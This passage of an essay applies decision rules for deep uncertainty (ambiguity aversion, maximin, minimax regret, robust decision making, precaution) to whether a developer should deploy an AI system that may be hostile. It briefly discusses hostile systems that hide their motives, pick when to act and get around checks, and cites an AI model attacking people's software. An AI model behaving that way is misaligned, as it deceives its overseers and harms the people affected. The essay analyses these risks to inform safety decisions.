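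The maxmin rule doesn't raise her credence to 0.30, even though she acts as if it were that high. If she were offered a ticket that pays 100 if the system is hostile, she would value it at 2, its lowest expected value, which comes from the 0.02 end of her range. No single credence explains both choices, just as none explains Ellsberg's. If a regulator asks her how likely hostility is, she should answer "between 0.02 and 0.30", because if she said 0.30, the regulator might add a second margin for the unknown odds.

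### Paying not to know

The statistician Howard Raiffa raised an early objection to Ellsberg. He compared two packages, each of which uses the toss of a fair coin to choose between two bets. The first gives the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The second gives the bet on black for heads and the bet on "red or yellow" for tails. Someone with the usual preferences prefers the first package however the coin lands, yet both packages win with probability exactly 1/2. Ellsberg answered that Raiffa had changed the original choices, so Raiffa's result was irrelevant.

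The problems that arise when people receive information between decisions are harder to dismiss. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that ambiguity aversion fails a test of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler had proposed. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person wouldn't regret it after somebody explained its implications.

Suppose somebody plans to bet on "black or yellow" and will learn whether the ball is yellow before she settles her bet. If it is, she wins. If it isn't, she may choose again between red and black. Her probability for red then ranges from 1/3 to 1 and her probability for black from 0 to 2/3, so under the maxmin rule she switches to red. She ends up with "red or yellow", the bet she rejected at the start. If she had paid a small fee to keep the option of betting on black, then whatever the colour of the ball, she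 would be worse off than if she had taken "red or yellow" for free.

She could avoid this by foreseeing the switch and refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow. On the maxmin rule, she would pay up to $33 not to find out. She could also make herself stick to her plan, but then money she has already spent would affect her choice. Suppose she can buy the $100 prize for yellow in advance. If it costs $30, she buys it, and then bets on black if the ball isn't yellow. If it costs $40, she doesn't buy it, and bets on red. By the time she bets, she knows the ball isn't yellow and can't recover any money she spent, so she faces the same gamble either way.

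The safety test that widened the developer's range can create the same problem. Suppose she starts from an exact credence of 0.04 and plans to deploy fully. The test would reveal whether her system recognises it, but she again can't tell whether hostile systems recognise it three times as often as benign ones or a third as often. Either result would leave her with a range from about 0.014 to 0.11, and under the maxmin rule she would then choose limited deployment. Before the test, she values limited deployment at 0.56 less than full deployment. Ambiguity aversion, which is supposed to make her careful, would therefore lead her to give up as much as 0.56 to avoid a free safety test and go ahead with full deployment.

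Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that people like her don't dislike information itself. She weighs the value of learning something against losing the ability to carry out her present plan. If she could bind herself to the plan, she would have no reason to refuse the information. He adds that theories of ambiguity can keep any two of three attractive features: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, basing choices only on what can still happen, and sticking to plans. He thinks the critics are expressing their own taste for one of these features when they call the result embarrassing.

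I think Siniscalchi shows that such a person need not be confused. But to use Siniscalchi's remedy, the developer would have to promise to deploy the system fully regardless of the test result, and that promise would be hard to defend to anyone else.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend ambiguity aversion with the example of a government deciding whether to attack a country that it suspects of building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the country's technology and intentions. If attacking is best at a probability of 90% but not at 20%, they think it would be irrational for the government to pick 90% because a theory demands a number, and then go to war. They argue that rationality requires beliefs to have some support and choices to be consistent. Sometimes we can't do both, and then breaking Savage's principle may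 be the lesser fault. They admit that the worst-case rule isn't perfectly rational either.

This is a good reason to distrust a decision that depends on an invented number, but it doesn't show that unknown odds deserve an extra penalty. In the war example, the government could also treat peace as the default and depart from it only for a good reason. The two approaches might lead to different choices, because a hostile country with nuclear weapons could be worse than the war.

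Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people avoid unknown odds out of habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers us a bet often knows more than we do or can influence the result, as with a used car or a horse race. Wariness is sensible in those cases, but people carry it over to an urn that nobody is manipulating. On this view, caution about unknown odds is right when a better-informed party may act against us.

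A hostile AI system would be such a party. It might know its own motivations, and it could choose when to act on them. However, no opponent decided whether training would make it hostile. The developer can allow for a cunning system by trusting its test results less, or by expecting a larger loss if it is hostile. These adjustments change her estimates and would make sense even if she did not dislike unknown odds.

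### When delay has the unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion favoured caution in the deployment example partly because the value of delay was exactly 0. But if a less careful rival might deploy first while the developer waits, and she doesn't know how likely this is or how badly it would turn out, the expected value of delay ranges from −30 to 0.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
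|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | −20 | 8 |
| Limited deployment | 1.8 | 5.72 |
| Delay, with a possible rival | −30 | 0 |

Limited deployment is still the best option if it is available. But if she has to choose between full deployment and delay, perhaps because nobody can supervise the system closely enough for a limited release, the maxmin rule now favors full deployment. When delay was worth 0 for certain, the rule favored delay, even though her credence that the system is hostile is the same in both cases.

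The result depends on whether the lowest value of delay is above or below −20. If the rival could lower it only to −10, she should delay. So an advocate of caution has to show both that nobody knows what an advanced system will do and that we know more about what will happen if we hold back, or at least that the worst case of holding back is milder. An advocate of rapid deployment has to show the opposite, since a vague fear of rivals can lower the bottom of the range of values for delay as easily as a vague fear of AI can raise the credence in hostility.

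### Unknown odds in doing good

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) observes a similar reversal in charitable giving. Many people who want to do the most good would rather fund poverty relief than work against existential risks, even when the latter has the higher expected value. They often explain this as risk aversion. The paper argues that this explanation works only if they are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make, and that a similar problem arises with ambiguity aversion.

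Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe with a value of −100 has a probability between 0.02 and 0.30. One donation would halve that probability. Another would relieve poverty and add a value of 2 for certain.

| Gift | Expected difference the gift makes | Expected value of how the world goes |
|---|---|---|
| Relieving poverty | 2 | −28 to 0 |
| Halving the risk | 1 to 15 | −15 to −1 |

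A donor who applies the maxmin rule to the difference she makes gives to the poor, because 2 is more than 1. If she applies it to how the world goes, she funds work on the risk, because −15 is better than −28. She dislikes unknown odds equally in both cases. The world's prospects were already uncertain, and funding work on the risk makes them less so. But if that work could make a catastrophe more likely, aversion to ambiguity about the world might count against it too.

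Greaves and colleagues argue that caring in this way about one's own difference is in tension with benevolence, the desire for the world to go better. This concern can also lead a group to defeat its own aims. If two people are each offered one of Elga's two bets, someone who looks only at the worst expected result of her own bet will refuse it, even if she knows the other person has accepted. Someone who looks at the total will accept in that case, because the two bets together guarantee a gain.

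The forum post *Better difference-making views* objects that being risk-averse about the difference one makes privileges a default option, and says that some of its arguments extend to ambiguity. A developer who treats delay as the default has to be careful about this. If she measures every option by the difference it makes compared with delay, delay will always be worth exactly 0, so it will look like the choice with known odds even if she has no idea what her rivals will do while she waits.

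## Decision rules for when no probability can be defended

Ambiguity aversion needs a set of probabilities, and the developer may be unable to defend even the ends of her range. Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" when nobody can defend or agree on the probabilities, or when some of the possibilities are unknown. In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, the economist Ken Binmore recalls that even Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory of rational choice outside a "small world", roughly a problem simple enough to think through in advance.

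Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that a government can choose coherently when several theories fit its data, without picking one and acting as if it were true. The developer is in much the same position, since benign and hostile motivations both fit what she has seen. Several rules would let her choose without saying how likely each is.

### Three rules that need only the payoffs

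Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, compares options by their worst outcomes. The worst outcome is −90 for full deployment, −8 for limited deployment and 0 for delay, so the developer delays. She would make the same choice under maxmin expected utility if her range of probabilities ran from 0 to 1.

Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) observes that someone who uses maximin to choose a treatment ignores the data from a trial, whatever they are. Likewise, a thousand clean audits wouldn't change the developer's choice as long as the system could still be hostile. The choice would also stay the same if limited deployment of a benign system were worth a million instead of 6.

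Savage's minimax regret rule has the developer compare each option with the best she could have done if she had known the truth. The shortfall is her regret, and she picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if hostile | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Limited deployment | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Delay | 10 | 0 | 10 |

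She chooses limited deployment. "Regret" here means how far an option falls short of the best one, not how she will feel. An option with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the system turns out to be like.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another rule in 1951, in a series of short notes that *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses. It scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. If *α* is the weight on the worst, full deployment scores 10 − 100*α*, limited deployment 6 − 14*α* and delay 0. The developer therefore chooses full deployment if *α* is below about 0.047, limited deployment if it is between 0.047 and 0.43, and delay if it is higher.

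These are the same thresholds as for *p*, because the worst outcomes in this table happen to be the ones with a hostile system. But *α* measures pessimism, not credence. Suppose somebody offers the developer a ticket that pays 100 if the system is hostile. She values it at 20 if her credence in hostility is 0.2, but at 80 if her *α* is 0.2, because winning is the best outcome and gets the remaining weight of 0.8. Binmore argues that only equal weights are rational, and at *α* = 0.5 she would delay. If she isn't persuaded, she has to defend a degree of pessimism in place of the credence she couldn't defend.

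### An option that nobody takes

Suppose a regulator bans full deployment, which the developer wasn't going to choose anyway. The ban still changes her choice under minimax regret. The most she can now get from a benign system is 6, so the largest regret from delay falls from 10 to 6. The largest regret from limited deployment is still 8, so she now delays.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives a similar case in the opposite direction. An investor who wants to minimize the largest possible regret compares four stocks, and the best two by this rule have largest regrets of 26 and 27. Then a new stock becomes available that would do very well in one economic scenario and be worth nothing in the others. Adding it raises the leader's largest regret to 30 and leaves the runner-up's at 27, so the investor switches to the runner-up and doesn't buy the new stock.

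The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Manski replies, following the economist Amartya Sen, that breaking such a formal requirement is not enough to condemn a rule. This reply has some merit. If regret is the distance from the best available option, it should change when that option is removed, and a developer who cannot deploy fully gives up less by waiting.

Other people often decide which options are on the list, so they can manipulate the choice. An executive who wanted a limited release could get one by keeping a reckless proposal on the agenda, knowing that nobody would choose it.

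The reversal goes away if the developer can defend her range of 0.02 to 0.30 and measures regret in expected value. Her largest regrets are then 21.8 for full deployment, 2.28 for limited deployment and 8 for delay. If full deployment is no longer an option, she still chooses limited deployment, because it is better than delay at every credence in the range. In this example, at least, the menu problem came from treating the probability as completely unknown.

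### Why no rule meets every requirement

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum, examines which reasonable requirements each of these rules meets. The version published in 1954, which became the standard reference, shows that no rule can meet them all.

| Requirement | What it rules out | Rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Column duplication | Changing our choice because we split a state into two with the same payoffs | Equal probabilities |
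| Row adjunction | Reordering the old options because a new one appears | Minimax regret |
| Column linearity | Changing our choice because of a bonus that comes in one state whatever we do | Maximin, Hurwicz's rule |
| Convexity | Ranking a coin toss between two equally good options below either | Hurwicz's rule |
| Strong dominance | Failing to prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better | Maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule |

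The third row has a surprising effect on the deployment example. Suppose the company has made a side bet that pays 100 if the system is hostile, whatever the company does with it. Full deployment is then worth 10 in either case, limited deployment is worth 6 if the system is benign and 92 if it is hostile, and delay is worth 0 or 100. The differences between the options in each case are the same as before, yet a developer who uses maximin switches from delay to full deployment, because the worst outcome is now failing to use a benign system. Someone with insurance does have less to fear from a hostile system, as a defender of maximin could say, but that is a strange reason to go from delaying the system to deploying it fully.

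Hurwicz's rule violates convexity. Suppose two options each pay 10 in a different one of three states and nothing in the other two. Each scores 10(1 − *α*). Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of 5 in two of the states and 0 in the third, which scores only 5(1 − *α*).

Nobody has to accept every requirement in the table, so the dispute is about which ones to give up. Gustafsson's short proof in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022) makes the conflict easy to see. Here are his numbers with the developer's labels.

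| Option | Benign | Hostile, wants money | Hostile, wants control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before we split "hostile" in two, A paid 2 if the system was benign and 1 if it was hostile, and B paid the reverse. Someone with no idea which is more likely should be indifferent between them. If splitting a state changes nothing, she should still be indifferent. She should also be indifferent between B and C, because they differ only in that the payoffs for the outer two states are swapped. It follows that A and C are equally good, but C is never worse than A and pays more if the system wants money.

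Gustafsson would rather keep dominance and conclude that every plausible rule depends on how we divide up the states. The standard complaint against assigning equal probabilities then applies to rival rules too. He considers treating two states as distinct only if some possible act would turn out differently in them, but admits that this would probably produce a vast number of states. It certainly would for motivations, because for almost any two goals a system might have, some act would turn out better if the system had one goal than if it had the other.

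Denœux draws nearly the opposite lesson from a theorem by Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow. Their dominance requirement is weaker, since it allows an option to tie with one that is never worse and sometimes better. They show that only the best and worst outcomes of each option can matter, given this weaker requirement, row adjunction, column duplication, symmetry and some technical assumptions. Denœux takes this as strong support for Hurwicz's rule. The two disagree about whether such a tie is tolerable. It does look bad, because Hurwicz's rule treats two options with the same best and worst outcomes as equally good even if one is better in every other state. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) responds to this problem by taking intermediate outcomes into account.

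The axioms for maximin also need an assumption that the deployment table doesn't meet. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. In the table, a benign system yields between 0 and 10, and a hostile one between −90 and 0. If no other payoffs were possible, the axioms would equally allow a rule that ignored the hostile column and chose full deployment. The axiomatic argument for maximin therefore depends on allowing for outcomes the table leaves out, such as an accident caused by a benign system, which would make the payoffs overlap.

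*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes a rule that lets some states count more than others without giving them probabilities. It multiplies the payoffs in each state by the state's "degree of membership". Suppose "benign" has a degree of 1 and "hostile" a degree of *m*. The largest regret is then 90*m* for full deployment and the greater of 4 and 8*m* for limited deployment, so full deployment is the better choice if *m* is below about 0.044. That is close to the threshold for *p*, and the developer would have as much trouble defending a value of *m* as a value of *p*.

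### Rules that allow more than one answer

The rules so far rank every pair of options. A developer with a range of probabilities might prefer a rule that ranks options only as far as her beliefs support. Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Under E-admissibility, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value at some probability in the range. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) calls E-admissibility the liberal rule.

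When the range is 0.02 to 0.30, the two rules agree about the deployment example. Full and limited deployment are each best at some probabilities in the range, so both are permissible. Delay is always worse than limited deployment, so it is forbidden.

The decision rules can give different answers when there are more options. Suppose the developer could also choose a broad deployment with moderate checks, worth 7 if the system is benign and −33 if it is hostile.

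| Credence in hostility | Full | Moderate checks | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 6.2 | 5.72 |
| 0.045 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.37 |
| 0.30 | −20 | −5 | 1.8 |

Moderate checks are not the best option at any probability in the range, so E-admissibility forbids them. Maximality permits them because they beat limited deployment at a probability of 0.02 and full deployment at 0.30. Mogensen criticizes maximality for permitting choices that no probability in the range would support.

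But under E-admissibility, too, whether an option is permitted can depend on which others are available. The rule permits moderate checks when the only alternative is full deployment, and when the only alternative is limited deployment, but forbids them when all three options are available. It also rules out the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, since no single probability supports both. Mogensen finds maximality at least as good overall as its rivals, though maximality, like E-admissibility, lets a person turn down both of Elga's bets and miss a sure gain.

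| Rule | What the developer supplies besides payoffs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Nothing | Delay |
| Minimax regret | Nothing | Limited |
| Hurwicz's rule | A weight on the worst outcome | Full below 0.047, limited up to 0.43, delay above |
| Equal probabilities | A list of possibilities | Delay, if the list is "benign, hostile" |
| Maxmin expected utility | The range 0.02 to 0.30 | Limited |
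| E-admissibility or maximality | The range 0.02 to 0.30 | Full or limited |

The range permits full deployment while equal probabilities lead to delay because the range leaves out 1/2. It does so only because the developer has some reason to think that hostile motivations are fairly unlikely, a reason that someone who settles on 1/2 has not used. This is why keeping a range can lead to less caution than settling on 1/2, even though it seems to admit more ignorance.

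If she gave up that reason and widened her range to run from 0 to 1, delay would become permissible, because it is the best option above 0.43, and full deployment would remain permissible. Under these rules, widening a range can never forbid an option that was permissible before. Greater ignorance therefore gives her more options, including reckless ones, and only a different kind of rule would require her to be careful because of it.

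### When almost everything is permissible

Mogensen argues that this freedom becomes too great when the effects of our actions are hard enough to foresee. He compares Make-A-Wish, which pays for treats for seriously ill children at an average of about $7,500 each, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. On the estimates he cites, spending $7,500 on nets does as much good as saving between two and ten young children. It seems obvious that the Against Malaria Foundation does more good.

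But that comparison counts only the direct effects. A priest in Passau once told a colleague that he had saved a boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. Effects like that continue through the rest of history, and we cannot predict them. With bed nets, we do not even know the direction of some fairly immediate effects. When fewer children die, the population may grow, or it may shrink because parents choose to have fewer children, and studies support both possibilities. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation. Each of these could slightly change the chance of human extinction, and when the whole future is at stake, even a tiny change in that chance outweighs everything else in the calculation.

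Some philosophers think these unknown effects probably cancel out, which would let a developer easily compare two sets of consequences. Mogensen replies that we have particular reasons to expect good effects and particular reasons to expect bad ones, and no idea how to weigh them. He infers that a reasonable set of probabilities will include some that favour Make-A-Wish. Under maximality, somebody who wants only to do the most good may then give to either charity. He concedes that he can't prove the set must be that wide and is relying partly on intuition. He expects the same to hold for efforts to prevent extinction, including from AI, because there is so little evidence that they work.

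Even a little of this changes the result in the deployment example. At a credence of 0.30, limited deployment beats delay by only 1.8. If releasing the system might have side effects worth −2, perhaps by spurring on a rival, delay becomes permissible again. All three options are then permissible, so the rule can't help choose between them.

One response is to use E-admissibility, which may be stricter when there are many options. Suppose some probability assignments count against bed nets because they make harm from population growth likely. Those assignments presumably favour family planning over Make-A-Wish. If every assignment favours some option over Make-A-Wish, E-admissibility rules out Make-A-Wish, even if the better option differs between assignments. Mogensen takes this reply seriously but doubts that the better options exist, since many sensible-looking programmes turn out to achieve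 nothing.

*Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that maximality permits many options, but attributes this to how ambitious the goal is. Perhaps nobody should expect much guidance from an instruction to make all of history go as well as possible. When that goal leaves several options open, we can choose among them on other grounds, such as a duty not to harm people, without inventing a credence to settle the choice. If maximality permits either full or limited deployment, a developer might choose limited deployment because she thinks she should not expose strangers to a serious danger they never agreed to. She would need to defend that choice on moral grounds.

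Mogensen suspects that the usual conclusions about charity are right, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

### Testing a policy against many futures

Policy analysts who face deep uncertainty can use robust decision making. They start with some candidate policies, simulate each one by computer in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policy, or plan in advance what to do if those conditions arise. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

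In a small example, the probability of hostility is 0.02, 0.10 or 0.30, the loss from fully deploying a hostile system is 30, 90 or 900, and delay is worth either 0 or, if a careless rival goes first, −10. Combining these values gives 18 futures. An option is acceptable in a future if its expected value is within 5 of the best option's. Limited deployment is acceptable in all 18, full deployment in 10 and delay in 5.

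An analyst would next look for conditions under which limited deployment fails. All 18 futures are built on the assumption that its checks keep the loss from a hostile system to 8. If the probability of hostility is 0.30 and delay is worth 0, limited deployment stops being acceptable once that loss reaches about 31. So the developer should watch for signs that a system can get around its checks, and decide beforehand to withdraw the system if she sees them. This analysis seems more useful than a bare verdict for limited deployment, because she can see which assumption the verdict depends on.

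The method still requires judgement. If she had asked for options within 3 of the best, limited deployment would have failed in two of the futures. If she had included more futures in which hostile systems do little damage, full deployment would have been acceptable in a larger share of the futures. That share isn't a probability, and neither is the share of bad goals in a list of goals. A simulation also can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

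Several recent works recommend this way of thinking for AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that policies built on a single forecast tend to fail, either because people cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or because they agree and the forecast turns out to be wrong. AI companies have rules about when to hold back a model, but they have planned much less for what happens when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies. The authority running it could then spot gaps and conflicts in the plans before an emergency. People who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still say what they would do if they saw one coming.

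Mengesha also cites experiments in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses because each expects the others to hold back. This happens even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. So uncertainty may in practice make competing developers less careful, whatever effect it ought to have.

Others share this general outlook. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to make avoiding strategic disaster its top priority, whatever course advanced AI takes, and to keep its options open. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that governments shouldn't rely on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls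 for regulators who can act early and adjust quickly as conditions change.

Actual simulations are harder to find. Mengesha argues for robust decision making but doesn't run a simulation. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal to build the necessary software, reports no known use of the method for AI governance. It compares ordinary planning to preparing for a board game by working out the opponent's most likely sequence of moves, which becomes useless as soon as the opponent plays something else. It would be better to test a strategy in billions of games and learn where it tends to lose. But a board game has known rules, while a model of AI policy would have to include assumptions about what AI systems do when they gain power, which nobody knows.

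### What the choice of rule adds

With the same evidence, a developer may deploy fully, deploy in a limited way or delay, depending on which decision rule she uses. The rule adds a judgement about how to weigh the loss from trusting a hostile system against the benefit lost by not trusting a benign one. Probabilities would ordinarily determine that weighting, but here none can be defended. Milnor's result suggests that formal requirements won't determine it either, because people have to decide which requirements to give up.

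The choice of rule often depends on who is deciding and for whom. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, recommends maximin to people responsible for health, security or safety, and minimax regret to elected officials, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. The lecturer prefers equal probabilities for the students' own field because column duplication matters least there. These are sensible remarks about roles and responsibilities, and none depends on how likely any outcome is. In the deployment example, it would matter a good deal whether the company or other people would suffer the loss of 90.

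Two developers can therefore agree on everything they have learned about a system and still disagree about whether to release it, and more testing may not help. If one uses maximin to defend delay, she should admit that no audit would change her mind unless it ruled out hostility. If the other uses maximality, with a probability range of 0.02 to 0.30, to defend full deployment, he should admit that the rule also permits limited deployment.

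## The case for precaution under uncertainty

A developer who follows maximin holds back her system no matter how useful it might be or how unlikely it is to be hostile. The usual case for precaution is more selective because it also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm and what people could learn by waiting.

1. Nobody can exclude the possibility that an advanced AI system has hostile motivations.
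2. If a powerful system does have them, the harm would be vast and irreversible.
3. Waiting costs much less than that, and people can use the time to learn.
4. So anyone who wants to deploy the system must first show that it is safe.

The conclusion assigns a burden of proof, which determines what happens when the evidence stays inconclusive. Someone who maximises expected value doesn't need one, because she can always act on her own probability estimate. A burden of proof matters to a developer who can't justify any particular estimate, and to a regulator dealing with companies that each argue for a different one.

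### Credible possibilities and Pascal's mugging

Nobody can rule out that a new invention, however ordinary, will cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 that if a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, it is also enough to forbid the precaution, which might itself cause a catastrophe. Writers on precaution have mostly accepted this objection, and they seem to agree, as the philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports, that a threat has to be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched one, to justify precaution.

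Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named and Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue, illustrates the danger of ignoring this. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. The man doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the sum until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet.

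The deployment example can go wrong in the same way. If full deployment of a hostile system causes a loss of *L*, full and limited deployment are equally good when *p* = 4/(*L* − 4). This threshold is 0.047 for a loss of 90, but only about 1 in 22,500 for a loss of 90,000. An advocate of precaution who answers every low estimate of *p* by describing a worse catastrophe is arguing like the mugger. Offering evidence about *p* avoids this problem, and Mythos 5's attacks on real people's software are such evidence, at least for misalignment.

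In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argues that the risk from superintelligence warrants urgent research and precautionary measures even if its probability is small. He thinks reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. His 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives. If its arrival brought a 5% chance of catastrophe, the overall probability would be 0.05%, which would rule out full deployment only if the loss were above about 8,000. But Chappell asks only for research and some precautions, and measures that sacrifice little can be worth taking at that probability even when refusing to deploy is not.

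In January 2026, an AI researcher commenting on his essay gave superintelligence far less than a 1% chance of arriving in any particular decade, said current systems lack an essential ability to identify and learn what they can't do, and argued that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. By July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The researcher's objection about timing therefore looks weak now.

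Another commenter asked whether we should also give Hinduism a 1% chance of being correct, since it has over a billion adherents and the stakes are very large. A third participant replied that advanced AI, unlike a supernatural claim, doesn't conflict with known science, and that serious companies are spending huge sums to build it. This seems right, and it suggests that a probability is credible, unlike the mugger's, when we can explain how the event would come about in a way consistent with what we know. A further commenter, who disagrees with Chappell mostly about the probability, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at about 1 in 10 million. With *p* that low, the loss would have to exceed 40 million to rule out full deployment.

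Choosing a threshold for "credible" brings back some of the original difficulty. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) considers a precautionary rule that protects any AI system with a significant probability of being sentient. The rule needs a threshold, and we can't apply it with confidence if we can't tell whether a system is above that threshold. A developer whose probability estimates range from 0.02 to 0.30 has this problem with a threshold of 0.10. A threshold of 0.01 avoids the problem, but so many other dangers would also meet it that the required precautions would have to be modest.

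### Losses without a limit

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the worry about vast harm its most striking form in a 2009 paper on climate change. Suppose that future income will be e^*Y* times today's, and that an extra unit of income is worth more to people the poorer they are, in proportion to income^(−*η*). The amount they should give up today for one more certain unit in the future is

*β* · E[e^(−*ηY*)]

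where *β* is a discount for time. If *Y* follows a normal distribution and people know its spread, this amount is finite. If they have to estimate the spread from a limited record, then on standard assumptions Bayes' rule gives them a distribution with fatter tails, in which the probability of a very negative *Y* shrinks only as a power of *Y*. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially as *Y* falls, which is faster, so the expectation is infinite. However long the record, they should give up everything they have for a little security.

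In this model, not knowing how widely outcomes vary raises the probability of catastrophe. It makes extreme results more probable in both directions, and the bad ones count for more. This supports the first of the two claims about ignorance, but a developer who wonders whether her system is benign or hostile has no comparable quantity to estimate.

William Nordhaus objected that the infinite expected loss requires people's welfare to fall without limit as income approaches zero, and that societies accept some small risks of ruin. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the infinity disappears if we cap the value of an extra unit of income. Weitzman accepted that any usable calculation needs some limit, and concluded that the answer depends heavily on where we set it. The deployment table limits losses to −90, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also can't help us choose between two options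 with unlimited losses, and delay might be such an option if a reckless rival is close behind.

A person can give extra weight to bad outcomes without any infinities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this risk-avoidance and argues that it supports precaution better than ambiguity aversion does. One simple version squares the probability of the better outcome. At *p* = 0.04, full deployment is then worth −90 + 0.96² × 100 = 2.16 and limited deployment is worth −8 + 0.96² × 14 = 4.90, so the developer chooses limited deployment. She would make the same choice even if a long record had established that *p* was 0.04. Risk-avoidance therefore supports caution about AI, but it doesn't make uncertainty about an AI's motivations a reason for that caution.

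### What waiting can buy

Irreversibility is a reason for care even when the possible loss is modest. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on land that nobody could later restore. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should value leaving the land alone more highly than the average outcomes she expects today would suggest, even if she doesn't mind risk, because she can act on what she learns only if she hasn't already built.

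Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.04 and, for simplicity, can only deploy fully or delay. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a benign system from 10 to 8.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy fully now | 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy fully | 4.08 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and deploy only if the system is benign | 7.68 |

The difference of 3.6 between the last two rows is the value of keeping the option open. If the year might not settle the question, waiting is better than deploying now only when the chance that it will is above about 53%. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* ask for something like this when they say society "may need the option to buy time".

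The economists assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone built anything. But developers learn much about AI systems only by building and using them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pausing in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, waiting is more useful now because companies did not wait earlier. Limited deployment may also teach the developer more than delay would, while still letting her shut the system off.

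*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this trade-off. A pause gives researchers time to make later development safer, but adds exposure to danger while they work. If *H* is the total hazard, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Suppose *H* is 0.20 without a pause, which gives a probability of 18.1%. If a month's pause removes 0.010 of later hazard and adds 0.004 during the pause, the probability falls to 17.6%. If it removes only 0.002 and adds the same 0.004, the probability rises to 18.3%. The simplest version of the model assumes that a lab resumes where it stopped, but a real lab would probably have more computing power by then and could move faster, which might undo part of the benefit.

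### When waiting is the danger

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He reasons that everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves enormously. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people now alive even if the probability of doom is as high as 97%. He doesn't claim that such a risk is acceptable, and a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that he left out the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's whole future. Someone who gives much weight to future generations would accept far less risk.

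Bostrom's argument still weakens the premise that waiting does little harm, because deaths during a delay are also irreversible. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. For many settings of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This plan fits the theory of option value fairly well, because researchers can study a finished system during the pause, before the irreversible step.

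A pause might also be hard to end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause would probably turn into a long slump. This is speculative, but if it is even partly right, a pause meant to preserve options would also remove some.

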